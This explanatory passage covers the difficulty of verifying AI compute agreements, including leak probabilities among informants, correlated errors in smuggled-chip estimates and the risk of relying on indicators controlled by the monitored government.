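Leaks from people are especially hard to prevent at a large site because so many people know about it. If 1,000 builders, engineers and suppliers know about a project, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that all stay silent is 37 per cent for one year and 5 per cent for three. With 100 people, the chance of a silent year is 90 per cent. Small projects are therefore harder to discover through informants as well as by satellite. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a government that frightens one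 worker into silence can probably frighten them all.

Agreement between estimates also calls for caution. Epoch AI estimated smuggled compute twice, from chips leaving legal channels (median 530,000 H100-equivalents) and from the black market inside China (median 700,000). The similar results are reassuring, but both estimates use some of the same cases. If the reports behind those cases are wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and combining them will make the answer look more certain than it is.

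Adding indicators can make verification less reliable if the watched party controls them. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on aid programmes run by corruptible officials, where adding indicators of poverty can worsen the choice of recipients because it makes eligibility harder to check. Electricity records and customs declarations may both come from the government being verified, so both could be false at once. Satellite images don't depend on that government's honesty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without relying on another country's cooperation.
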